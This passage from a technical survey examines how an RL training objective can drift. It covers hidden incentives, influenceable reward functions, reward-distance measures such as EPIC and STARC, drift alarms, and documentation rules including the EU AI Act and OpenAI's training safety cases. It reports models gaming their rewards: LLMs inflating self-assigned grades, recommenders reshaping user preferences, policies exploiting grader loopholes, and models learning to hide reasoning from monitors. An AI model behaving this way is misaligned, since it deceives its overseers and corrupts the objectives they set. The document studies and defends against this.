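Ordinary policy-gradient training resembles the design that accepts correction, because each update depends only on scores under the current objective. Suppose an unusual answer scores 0.1 below average now but would shift the next reward model so that all later answers score 1 point higher. The update reflects only the 0.1 shortfall, so it makes the answer less likely. One could therefore reply to Armstrong and Everitt that their agents plan across changes of objective, whereas a policy trained on separate episodes has no incentive to steer later updates.

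The reply is correct about that calculation. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether the reply also holds for whole training systems. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not learn the behaviour more often than chance even with ample capacity and experience. They asked whether changing the training procedure could reveal a hidden incentive while the rewards stayed the same.

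The experiment used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The discount factor was 0, so the agent should ignore the next reward and defect. Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, did so almost without exception.

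The team then added an outer loop of population-based training, which replaces unsuccessful learners with copies of successful ones. The inner update still had a discount of 0, but many agents now learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent copying. The selection step used only the reward from the last move of each interval. Learners that had cooperated on the move before received 1 extra point on that last move, so selection favoured learners that tended to cooperate, although no individual update favoured cooperation.

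Two control experiments separated the possible causes. In one, REINFORCE replaced population-based training as the outer loop and maximised the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, which points to the longer time span as a cause. In the other, population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1, so it must also have worked in another way. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it picked up on a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and is now benefiting.

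The other control tested this explanation with Q-learning, a discount of 0 and no outer loop. If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn an average reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that mostly repeats its previous move mainly sees defection after defection, worth −0.5, and cooperation after cooperation, worth 0. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time. This required a special starting state and one artificial memory, without which the agents always learned to defect. The result therefore shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it occurs in practice.

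In a simulated news recommender, adding population-based training made accuracy rise faster and caused larger changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Krueger and colleagues had built these effects into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can amplify them. They also tried to remedy the problem by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of a learner's actions went to its successor. This brought cooperation in the game close to the baseline in most settings, but it did not work in the recommender.

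Developers of language models can create a similar outer loop manually. Suppose two branches of a run produce equally good answers, but one has led its reward model to add half a point for a phrase it uses often. If the developers score each branch with its own latest reward model and keep the one that scores higher, they select the branch that shifted its objective. Scoring both branches with the same fixed measure would remove that advantage.

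### Influence that pays immediately

A policy may also influence people's judgements in ways that raise its reward within a single episode. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose reward function can change in response to the system's actions. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would if the system did nothing.

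In one example, a recommender whose reward is the user's momentary reaction can turn that user into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy item scores −100 because the user dislikes it, and each later one scores 100 because the user's tastes have changed. Showing these items becomes the best policy once the system plans more than two steps ahead. A shorter horizon would prevent this, but a system that considers only the next step chooses clickbait, which increases engagement immediately and reduces trust later. A system with a longer horizon may avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes such incentives.

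They then compared eight possible objectives, including a person's initial preferences, final preferences and preferences at each moment. Each either rewarded undesirable influence in some example or was so restrictive that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy. Periodically retraining the reward model does not reliably correct the problem either, because a person whose preferences the system has already changed may express the new ones. Their deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would.

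Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, directly tested influence within an episode. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with REINFORCE to complete a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the prompts were the same, but the reward came from an external measure and the grade did not affect it.

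When Llama's own grade determined its reward on news summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the external score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05. A control model trained on the external score reached about 0.20 on it. The gap between self-assigned grade and external score was about 0.92 for summaries and about 0.20 for classifying film reviews. The gap for summaries was still about 0.55 when the grade did not affect the reward, so much of it was ordinary overconfidence. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75 per cent of answers right, so a model can learn the task and the manipulation together.

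Africa and Ting's models influenced the reward for the current answer, not a later update to the objective. But the same kind of influence can do both when the current score is also used to train a reward model. If flattery gets a higher rating, it increases the reward immediately, and the rating then helps train the next reward model to favour flattery, even if the learner doesn't plan across updates.

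### Influence without an incentive

A policy can even shift its objective when nothing in training rewards the shift. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a version of Qwen2.5-7B they had prepared so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it tended to give either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not.

The team collected four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a reward model on the best and worst answers to each prompt. In 41.21 per cent of these pairs, the better answer mentioned "AI" and the worse one did not. The reverse occurred in 0.12 per cent. In a survey of human raters, the figures were similar, at 36.05 and 1.31 per cent. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time, so it was not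 favouring the word itself.

The reward model nevertheless learned to favour the word. In 76.9 per cent of 1,000 new pairs with similar content, it gave the higher score to the answer with "AI". The average score was 5.84 with the word and 5.23 without it. After reinforcement learning on that reward model, the share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19.4 to 100 per cent. The comparisons recorded which answer people or GPT-4.1 preferred but not why, so the reward model gave higher scores for the word as well as for quality.

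The prepared model shows what can happen when an unwanted habit is correlated with answer quality, but not how often this correlation occurs in ordinary models. When Hahm and colleagues removed the correlation, the amplification disappeared. They also selected answers using independent reward models that did not favour the word "AI", and its frequency still increased because the good answers tended to contain it. A growing habit in the policy is therefore not enough to show that the objective has changed. Scores on matched pairs are better evidence because they test the reward model itself.

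### Recording the cause of each update

These results undermine the argument that training on separate episodes makes a learner unlikely to influence its objective. The policy gradient doesn't reward steering later updates, but selection between learners can, and a reward model can pick up a policy's habits without any steering. An auditor who has only the old and new reward models can see that they differ, but can't tell whether the difference came from new human judgements, a change in the policy's answers or a developer's decision.

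The record of each objective update should therefore identify the policy-generated data used to make it. An entry might show that reward model 7 replaced reward model 6 at step 12,000, that its training data included 5,000 comparisons of answers from checkpoints 9,000 to 11,500, and that the team retrained the reward model because scores had stopped rising. It should link to the prompts, the answers, the ratings and any rule that decided which answers people saw. If the raters saw only the best and worst of four answers, for example, the auditor also needs the discarded answers to reconstruct the comparison.

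With these data, an auditor can count how often a suspicious feature appears in preferred and rejected answers, as Hahm and colleagues did. The auditor can also apply Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual by generating answers to the same prompts with a fixed reference policy, collecting ratings under the same instructions and training a second reward model. If the two reward models disagree on matched pairs by more than repeated training runs normally do, the current policy's answers probably contributed to the change. Collecting the extra ratings costs much less when a model supplies them than when people do. The comparison works less well if the raters' own preferences have shifted in the meantime, so the record should include the date and the rater for each judgement.

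The same record should include the family tree of copies that an audit of population-based training needs. The tree should also cover branches that developers keep or discard by hand, and identify the version of the objective used to compute each score. Without the tree, an auditor could check every update in Krueger and colleagues' game, find that each one favoured defection, and be unable to explain a policy that cooperates.

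## From 2020: measuring how far an objective has moved

An auditor with a record of every update can find out when and why the objective changed. Finding how far it moved takes a separate measurement, and subtracting the old scores from the new ones often gives the wrong answer.

### Why the raw numbers mislead

Doubling every reward doubles every return, so the best policy remains the best even though all the numbers have changed. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two reward functions can also be almost equal everywhere yet rank all policies in opposite orders. This happens, for example, when one reward function is multiplied by a tiny number and by the negative of that number.

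Potential-based shaping is another change that can alter every number without altering the best policy. The designer gives each situation s a potential Φ(s), such as a robot's closeness to its goal, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for moving from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms cancel in pairs over a whole attempt. For example, arriving in the second situation adds γ times its potential, and leaving it subtracts the same amount. Only the potential of the starting situation remains, plus a final term that shrinks towards zero as the attempt gets longer. The policy cannot change where it starts, so shaping does not change the ranking of policies.

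These equivalences apply to the reward function on its own. Ziegler and colleagues' objective subtracts a KL penalty, weighted by β, from the reward model's score, so doubling the score while β stays fixed has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. An auditor using a distance that ignores scale must therefore track the scale separately.

### EPIC

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that ignores both rescaling and shaping. Computing it requires no policy training and takes three steps.

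1. Convert each reward function to a canonical form that removes shaping:

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters are situations and actions drawn at random from chosen distributions, and E is the average over those draws. A potential that raises the reward for arriving in s′ lowers the rewards for leaving it, so the first term in the brackets cancels its effect. The second term cancels the effect of the potential at s, and the third removes any constant.

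2. Draw many transitions (s, a, s′) from a chosen coverage distribution and compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. Rescaling either function does not affect the correlation.

3. Convert the correlation to a distance, D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Even a correlation of 0.8 gives a distance of √0.1, or about 0.32.

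Suppose an old grader scores four answers to a prompt 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a new one scores them 1, 3, 2 and 4. The correlation is 0.8 and the distance 0.32. New scores of 1, 2, 4 and 3 would give the same distance but affect training differently. The first swap changes which two answers are above average, and so which ones an update like Xiaomi's reinforces. The second keeps the same two above average but changes which answer is best, which matters more if developers keep only the top answer. An auditor should therefore check which answers' scores changed, as well as the distance.

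Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze in which a point has to get around a wall. Reward functions learned from numerical ratings and from preferences had EPIC distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward. Policies trained on them achieved average returns of −5.5 and −5.6, compared with −5.2 for training on the true reward. Two reward functions from another learning method had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies averaged −27 and −31. Across saved versions of each reward model, which is where an auditor would want to use EPIC, the distance also closely followed the loss in return.

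The team also proved an upper limit on the regret, the return lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward function:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖₂ measures the typical size of the rewards, and K is larger when the coverage distribution under-represents the transitions that the two best policies make. The limit is loose, because the same assumptions already keep the regret below 2K‖R‖₂/(1 − γ) for any pair of reward functions. The theorem therefore adds information only when D is below 1/8, which requires a correlation above about 0.97. For larger distances, the evidence for EPIC comes from experiments such as the maze.

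The measured distance also depends on the coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage, identical to the true one except for a higher reward near a false goal on the far side of the wall. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random play and 0.00005 on those from an expert, because neither often went near the false goal. On a mixture of the two, the distance was 0.40. Policies trained on Mirage scored about −30, so an auditor who had sampled only expert play would have approved a reward function that produced poor policies.

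### STARC

EPIC's canonical form combines situations and actions at random, including combinations that could never occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this evaluates a learned reward function on inputs unlike its training data, where its values are inaccurate. Skalse and colleagues, who included Gleave, made the more basic criticism that EPIC can assign a positive distance to reward functions that rank all policies identically. For example, if an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, a reward of 1 for both has the same average as a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other, but EPIC still measures a distance between them.

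STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that remove it by using the environment's actual responses to actions. One canonical form is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is the next situation that the environment really produces, and V is the average return from a situation under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. The method then divides each canonical reward function by its size and measures the distance between the results.

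For environments with finitely many situations and actions, a STARC distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Suppose a team replaces policy 1 with policy 2 because policy 2 earns a higher return under the new reward function. The loss in return under the old reward function, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns under that function, is at most a constant U times the distance. There is always some pair of policies for which this share is at least another constant, L, times the distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. EPIC gives neither guarantee in this form, because its limit on the loss is relative to the size of the rewards, which can be large even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same return.

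Gleave and colleagues had observed that no distance can provide the lower limit in every environment, because nothing is lost in an environment where actions have no effect. STARC provides the limit by fixing the environment, so the distance and its constants apply only to that environment. A distance of 0.2 on coding tasks and 0.2 on conversation therefore need not indicate equal risk.

In practice, STARC is only modestly more accurate than EPIC. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC's correlation with actual regret was 0.778, and that of the directly comparable STARC distance was 0.856. Estimates from samples can also be far too high. Using a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with a shaped copy of itself and estimated the distance at 0.90, when the true distance is 0. They estimated the distance to the negated function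 at 1.71, when the true distance is 2. The estimates ranked the reward functions correctly, but someone who saw only the 0.90 would wrongly infer a large change.

### Applying these distances to language models

*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists both EPIC-like distances and STARC among the ways to assess a reward model. Most published uses, though, are in robotics and simulated control. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) reports an EPIC distance of 0.49 for a simulated robot opening a door. One competing method scored 0.71, no better than an unrelated reward. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies EPIC to simulated walking and reaching. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer to language models, because its reward models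 process both images and text.

All three compare a learned reward with a known one. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances particularly when true rewards are available, which is rare for open-ended writing. An audit of changes can instead use a documented earlier version of the reward as its reference.

The calculation is also simpler for text, because when a grader gives one score to a complete answer, shaping only adds a number that depends only on the prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that this leaves the usual preference loss and every ranking within a prompt unchanged. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can therefore differ in how high they score all the answers to a prompt, and the training data doesn't determine which is right. An auditor can remove this difference by subtracting each prompt's average score from its answers'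 scores before computing the correlation. The subtracted averages still matter if the code compares answers to different prompts, for example by discarding every answer below a fixed score.

An objective can be close to the reference and still be bad. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined a robotics benchmark's reference rewards for walking and crawling. Nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward, and human raters judged the movement unnatural in all nine. A simple script that hopped while facing backwards scored about as well. Any new reward function close to these references would have the same fault.

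### Splitting a change in reward

Developers usually watch the average reward, which can rise because the policy improved or because the grader became more generous. If they keep the old grader versions in working order, they can separate the two by rescoring. Write M(θ, η) for the average reward of policy θ under objective η, with 0 for the earlier step and 1 for the later one:

M(θ₁, η₁) − M(θ₀, η₀) = [M(θ₁, η₀) − M(θ₀, η₀)] + [M(θ₁, η₁) − M(θ₁, η₀)]

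The first bracket, the policy part, compares the two policies under the old objective. The second, the objective part, compares the two objectives on the new policy's answers.

Suppose the logged reward rises from 0.60 to 0.72, but the new policy scores only 0.55 under the old grader. The policy part of the change is −0.05 and the objective part is +0.17. The policy has become worse as measured by the old grader, even though the logged reward has risen.

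The split depends on the order of the comparison. One could instead change the grader first, which requires the old policy's score under the new grader. Suppose this is 0.70:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| New policy | 0.55 | 0.72 |

Now the objective part is +0.10 and the policy part is +0.02. The policy got worse by the old standard and slightly better by the new one. Averaging the two orders gives −0.015 for the policy part and +0.135 for the objective part, but this hides the disagreement, so an audit should report all four scores. The new grader adds 0.17 to the new policy's average score and only 0.10 to the old policy's. The 0.07 difference measures how far the policy has moved towards behaviour that the new grader scores higher than the old one did. One would expect some difference of this kind after training on a new grader.

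Sampling error affects the two parts differently. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the auditor scores 400 answers from each policy, the policy part has a standard error of about 0.028, so the −0.05 could easily be due to chance. The objective part compares two scores for each answer, and if the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.2, its standard error is only 0.01. With 1,600 answers from each policy, the policy part's standard error falls to 0.014.

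An old reward model may also be unreliable on new answers, because it was trained on an earlier policy's writing and the new policy may use phrases or formats that were not in that data. A score of 0.55 could mean that the new answers are worse, or that they are good but of an unfamiliar kind. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) avoided this ambiguity by evaluating four rounds of retrained reward models against one fixed, much larger model that stood in for human raters. Real runs have no such standard, but a sample of human ratings collected regularly under unchanged instructions can serve the same purpose.

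When a grader uses rubrics, comparing the written criteria is no substitute for rescoring answers. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) tracked the rubrics generated for 100 fixed prompts between training steps 50 and 700. Among rubrics in a valid format, the share of criteria containing a concrete expected value rose from 10.1 to 18.0 per cent, and the share that were only labels fell from 20.9 to 9.9 per cent. According to the paper, these figures describe the form of the rubrics, not how well they distinguish good answers from bad ones. Scoring a fixed set of answers with the rubrics from both steps would measure that directly.

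Rescoring covers only existing answers, but an auditor may also want to know how a change will affect the policy's behavior. *RARE* (2026) tested this by training two branches from the same checkpoint for 20 steps on data in the same order, one with the original rubric and one with a revised version. GPT-5.4 judged the results by fixed criteria, and the revised branch led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and 0.79 after 20. Training a branch takes far more compute than rescoring, so it makes most sense for the few changes with a large objective part.

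### Small changes that add up

Suppose an automatic rule cuts the weight of a safety term by 1 per cent at each update. The weight halves in about 69 updates, since 0.99⁶⁹ is just under 0.5, and falls to a tenth of its original value after 230, even though no single update looks important.

The EPIC distance follows the same pattern. Suppose the reward is a quality score plus w times a safety score, where the two scores are uncorrelated, equally variable and free of shaping. As w falls from 1 to 0.5, each update moves the objective by 0.002 to 0.0025, and the distance from the starting version reaches 0.16. An alarm set at 0.05 would go off at update 21 if it compared each version with the starting one, but would never go off if it compared each version with the one before.

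An audit should therefore measure each new version against both its predecessor and a fixed reference. Comparison with the predecessor reveals sudden changes and which update caused them, while comparison with the reference reveals slow ones. The sum of the distances between successive versions is also useful. EPIC and STARC distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from the reference cannot exceed this sum, but it can be much smaller. If a weight falls by half and then recovers, the final distance is zero but the sum is large, and the policy has spent part of the run training on a different objective.

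Developers will also change the objective on purpose. After an approved change, they need a new baseline so that the alarm does not keep flagging it. They should also keep the original reference, because approved changes can add up just as automatic ones can.

### Setting an alarm

The simplest alarm runs a test after every update to check whether the average score on a fixed set of answers differs from its reference value, using the usual 5 per cent significance level. Even if nothing changes, 20 independent tests have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that a rolling test of this kind for models used as judges raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of streams in which nothing had changed.

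Methods for sequential change detection, which go back to work by Page in 1954, set the threshold for the whole period of monitoring. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general form: the monitor computes a statistic from all the readings so far and raises the alarm the first time it exceeds a limit b. A higher b means fewer false alarms but a longer delay before a real change is detected. In a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, the statistic is

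Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

where xₜ is the latest deviation from the reference in standard deviations and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. With k = 0.5 and a limit of 5, a lasting shift of one standard deviation adds about 0.5 per check and triggers the alarm after roughly ten. If the mean has not shifted, the sum tends to fall back to zero. This version detects increases, and a second one with the sign of xₜ reversed detects decreases.

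Average reward during training is a poor input for such a chart. The policy changes at every step, and each reading depends on the last, but simple methods of choosing the limit assume independent readings. Li's solution is to use anchors, which are answers with human ratings. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor, and the monitor tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human rating. Because the set of anchors and their ratings stay fixed, only a change in the judge can shift the average gap.

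Li's alarm works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The bettor starts with 1 unit, and each new gap multiplies the total by a factor above or below 1. If the judge has not changed, the expected total never rises, so the chance of reaching 100 units is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts. Li ran ten such series, covering five scoring criteria in two directions, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 10 per cent.

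In one test, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and a rescoring after every fifth item, the alarm detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. The median delay on the first dataset was 498 items, or about 100 rescorings. With 50 anchors and a rescoring after every twentieth item, the alarm detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. A method related to the CUSUM chart, calibrated to a similar rate of false alarms, detected the change in 8 per cent of runs on the first dataset.

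Li monitored finished products, where a drop in quality is unexpected. When both the product's scores and the anchors triggered alarms within a set period, Li's rule was to attribute the alarms to the judge alone. That rule would work poorly for a training run, where the policy and grader routinely change together. The anchors also work well in training, but measuring the effect on the policy's reward still requires the four-way comparison.

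An alarm based on averages also misses changes in how answers are ranked. If four answers score 1, 2, 3, 4 under one grader and 1, 3, 2, 4 under another, the mean is the same. In Li's data, the replacement judge's average for correctness moved by 0.008, but the two judges gave identical scores to only 70 per cent of the answers. An auditor should track the correlation with the reference grader as well as the mean.

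Some of that disagreement may be noise, because a judging model can score the same answer differently on different passes. If two passes by an unchanged grader correlate at 0.9, its EPIC distance from itself is 0.22. Averaging four passes on each side would lower the distance to about 0.12 if the errors are independent. The auditor should measure this baseline before the run starts and treat a distance between versions as a change only if it clearly exceeds the baseline.

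The choice of anchors limits what any of these methods can detect, as Mirage showed for EPIC. A set drawn only from the current policy's answers is especially risky. *RARE* found that as training went on, more of the original criteria gave full marks to all eight attempts at a prompt. Deleting such a criterion would not change the ranking of those attempts, so a comparison based on them would show no drift, even though training would no longer penalise a policy that stopped meeting the criterion. The set should therefore include typical good answers, weak answers from early checkpoints and known attempts to exploit the grader. Developers also need to keep the anchors out of the grader's training data, because a reward model trained on them could score them consistently while its scores for other answers changed. As the policy starts to produce new kinds of answer, developers can add a second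 set of anchors and report its results separately.

An alarm does not show whether the change was harmful. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using CUSUM charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an automated judge, and recommends that an alarm prompt a review of the system, the judge, the rubric and the mix of cases. It also warns that switching off a judge that blocks unsafe output may remove a safeguard. Automatically returning a training run to its previous grader carries a similar risk, because the new grader may have closed a loophole that the policy had learned to exploit. Pausing the run while someone examines the answers whose scores changed most avoids reopening the loophole.

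## From 2022: documentation and legal duties

An outsider can rescore answers with an old grader only if the developers kept it and are willing or required to share it. Since 2022, researchers, legislators and AI companies have proposed or adopted documentation requirements. Most of these requirements apply to a finished model or a product in use, so they only partly cover changes made during a training run.

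### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues argued that a series of model cards would not be enough, for three reasons. An update can undo earlier work to reduce harm. Model cards also leave out why the developers chose a learning method, what they expected from it and what evidence would change their minds. And people often use a model through an interface that stays the same while the model behind it changes. Like model cards, datasheets describe something fixed, in their case a dataset and how it was collected, but a system that learns from feedback generates much of its own data and changes that data over time.

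Their alternative, the Reward Report, has six sections:

| Section | What the developers record |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and the dates when the reward function is active |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the metrics in the reward, the metrics watched but left out of it, and known failures |
| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects, and how they can contest its decisions |
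| Implementation | The reward terms and their scaling, the algorithm, and the flow of data into retraining |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after deployment |
| System maintenance | The review schedule, the events that trigger an early review, and the change log |

The intended objective goes in the second section and the applied objective in the fourth, so a reader can compare them. The change log gives the date of each update and the reason for it. Developers should also record what they expect a scheduled change to do, so they can check the prediction at the next review.

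The most detailed worked case is a fictional deployment of a real traffic simulator, Project Flow. A controller recommends speeds and lanes to autonomous cars near a motorway exit in California to prevent stop-and-go traffic. Its reward is

r = v* − |v* − v| − 0.1 Σ max(1 − hᵢ, 0)

where v* is the desired speed of 25 metres per second, v is the actual speed of the traffic, and hᵢ is the gap in seconds between autonomous car i and the vehicle in front. The first term is a constant that makes longer simulations worth more, since a collision ends the simulation. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and three autonomous cars follow at 0.6 seconds, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.12 = 19.88.

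The log has six entries, from October 2020 to June 2021. In February, six weeks after deployment, the controller was earning less reward than the simulation had predicted, so the engineers lengthened the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres and retrained the controller. In April, officials noticed that it was holding back diesel vehicles. They began to track diesel traffic separately but did not change the reward, because accidents and complaints had not increased. In June, residents of a nearby city complained about diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials reviewed the log and concluded that the controller was discouraging those vehicles from using the exit.

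The reward formula stays the same throughout this story, so an auditor who compared only formulas would miss that the longer road changed the controller's training tasks. The case also contains a mistake typical of records that people keep by hand. Its section on known failures dates the first note of the diesel problem to version 0.3, but the note appears in the log under version 0.4. Because the deployment is fictional, the case isn't evidence that busy officials would keep such a log or consult it.

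MovieLens, a film recommender that has run since 1997, provides a real change of reward. Before version 4.0, it ranked films by predicted rating alone. Afterwards it used

0.9 × rank(predicted rating) + 0.1 × rank(ratings received in the past 10 days)

where each rank runs from 0 for the lowest film to 1 for the highest. Suppose one film ranks 0.95 for predicted rating and 0.20 for popularity, and another ranks 0.90 for both. The first film used to come out ahead. Under the new formula it scores 0.875 and the second scores 0.90, so the order reverses. The new term also gives the recommender some influence over its own objective, because people can rate only the films that it shows them, and those ratings count towards popularity.

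The report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, has gaps even though Gilbert and colleagues worked with the chatbot's designers. The entries for measurement details and engineering tricks are blank, and Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the model. The report does identify a likely source of bias in the feedback. Users reacted positively to only 4 per cent of the largest model's messages and flagged about 1 per cent as off topic, so the ratings available for retraining may come mostly from unusually good or bad replies. A classifier then discards feedback from users it labels hostile. Both kinds of selection affect what later versions of the chatbot learn, so an auditor would need the classifier's version history as well as the ratings.

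Gilbert and colleagues set up a public repository for contributions, but their completed examples are demonstrations, and neither EU law nor OpenAI's 2026 guidelines on training require the format. The format also suits systems updated every few weeks better than a run with thousands of steps. Ziegler and colleagues' controller could change the KL penalty at every step, and nobody would write an entry each time. A workable log would have one entry for the rule, with its target and limits, and a link to the automatic record of the penalty's values.

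### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the authorities on request. Annex XI lists the required contents, including the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The last item is the closest the Act comes to requiring a description of a language model's training objective.

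A provider could probably comply by describing the final objective and the general procedure. If a team replaced its reward model four times and doubled the weight of a safety term halfway through, the phrase in Annex XI would not clearly require the dates of those changes or the old weights. The duty to explain key design choices might cover the larger changes, but the provider initially decides which choices are key.

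The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show compliance, includes a documentation form. Signatories use it to give a general description of the main stages of training and explain important decisions. They also agree to update the form when the information changes and to keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. An auditor could therefore compare the stated objectives of two releases, but changes during a single run could still go unrecorded.

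Annex IV sets separate requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must again document what the system is designed to optimise for, along with relevant changes over its lifecycle and any changes they determined in advance. The lifecycle clause could cover a change in objective, such as a later version of a hiring system giving more weight to predicted length of employment. It is less clear whether the clause covers a weight that was raised and then lowered again before the system was first sold.

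Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while in operation. For a hiring system, these logs might help an investigator establish that it ranked an applicant fortieth on a particular day, but they would not include the reward weights the provider used to train it a year earlier.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their providers began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

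A company can organise its compliance around the released model, as OpenAI does. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models it has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal deployment where a model might circumvent oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company considers at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase risk. A new reward function that made a model less candid but no more capable might therefore not trigger a revision.

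### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have faced a similar problem with software that manufacturers want to keep retraining. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell a device. Once the FDA approves both, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

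FDA guidance from 2024 divides a plan for changing AI software into three parts. The first describes the intended changes, the second sets out how the company will collect data and retrain, test and release the update, and the third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. For example, a company might propose to retrain a program that detects lung nodules on images from a new scanner, and release the new version only if it still finds at least 90 per cent of the nodules in a fixed test set.

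EU law requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after sale, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it at the first assessment and documented it under Annex IV.

Neither scheme regulates the training of a general-purpose language model, but the idea is easy to apply there. Before a run, developers could specify that the KL penalty may vary between 0.01 and 0.05, that the weight on a safety term may not fall below a given minimum, and that any new grader must agree with the old one on a fixed set of answers. They could then log changes within these limits and seek approval for any others.

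Separate limits on weights can allow more movement than they appear to. If a quality weight and a safety weight both start at 1 and each may move by 20 per cent, the quality weight can rise to 1.2 while the safety weight falls to 0.8. The weight on safety relative to quality then falls by a third, although both weights are within their limits. A plan for a training run would therefore also need to limit the total distance from the reference objective.

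### Safety cases for training runs

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea before deployment. OpenAI proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on one of the most capable, or "frontier", models. It regards full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

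*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

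Unlike the EU rules, these guidelines deal directly with the training objective. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would review training data by hand and with AI agents, adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and prevent automated graders from seeing the model's chain of thought. The last measure is meant to avoid training the model to hide its reasoning from monitors.

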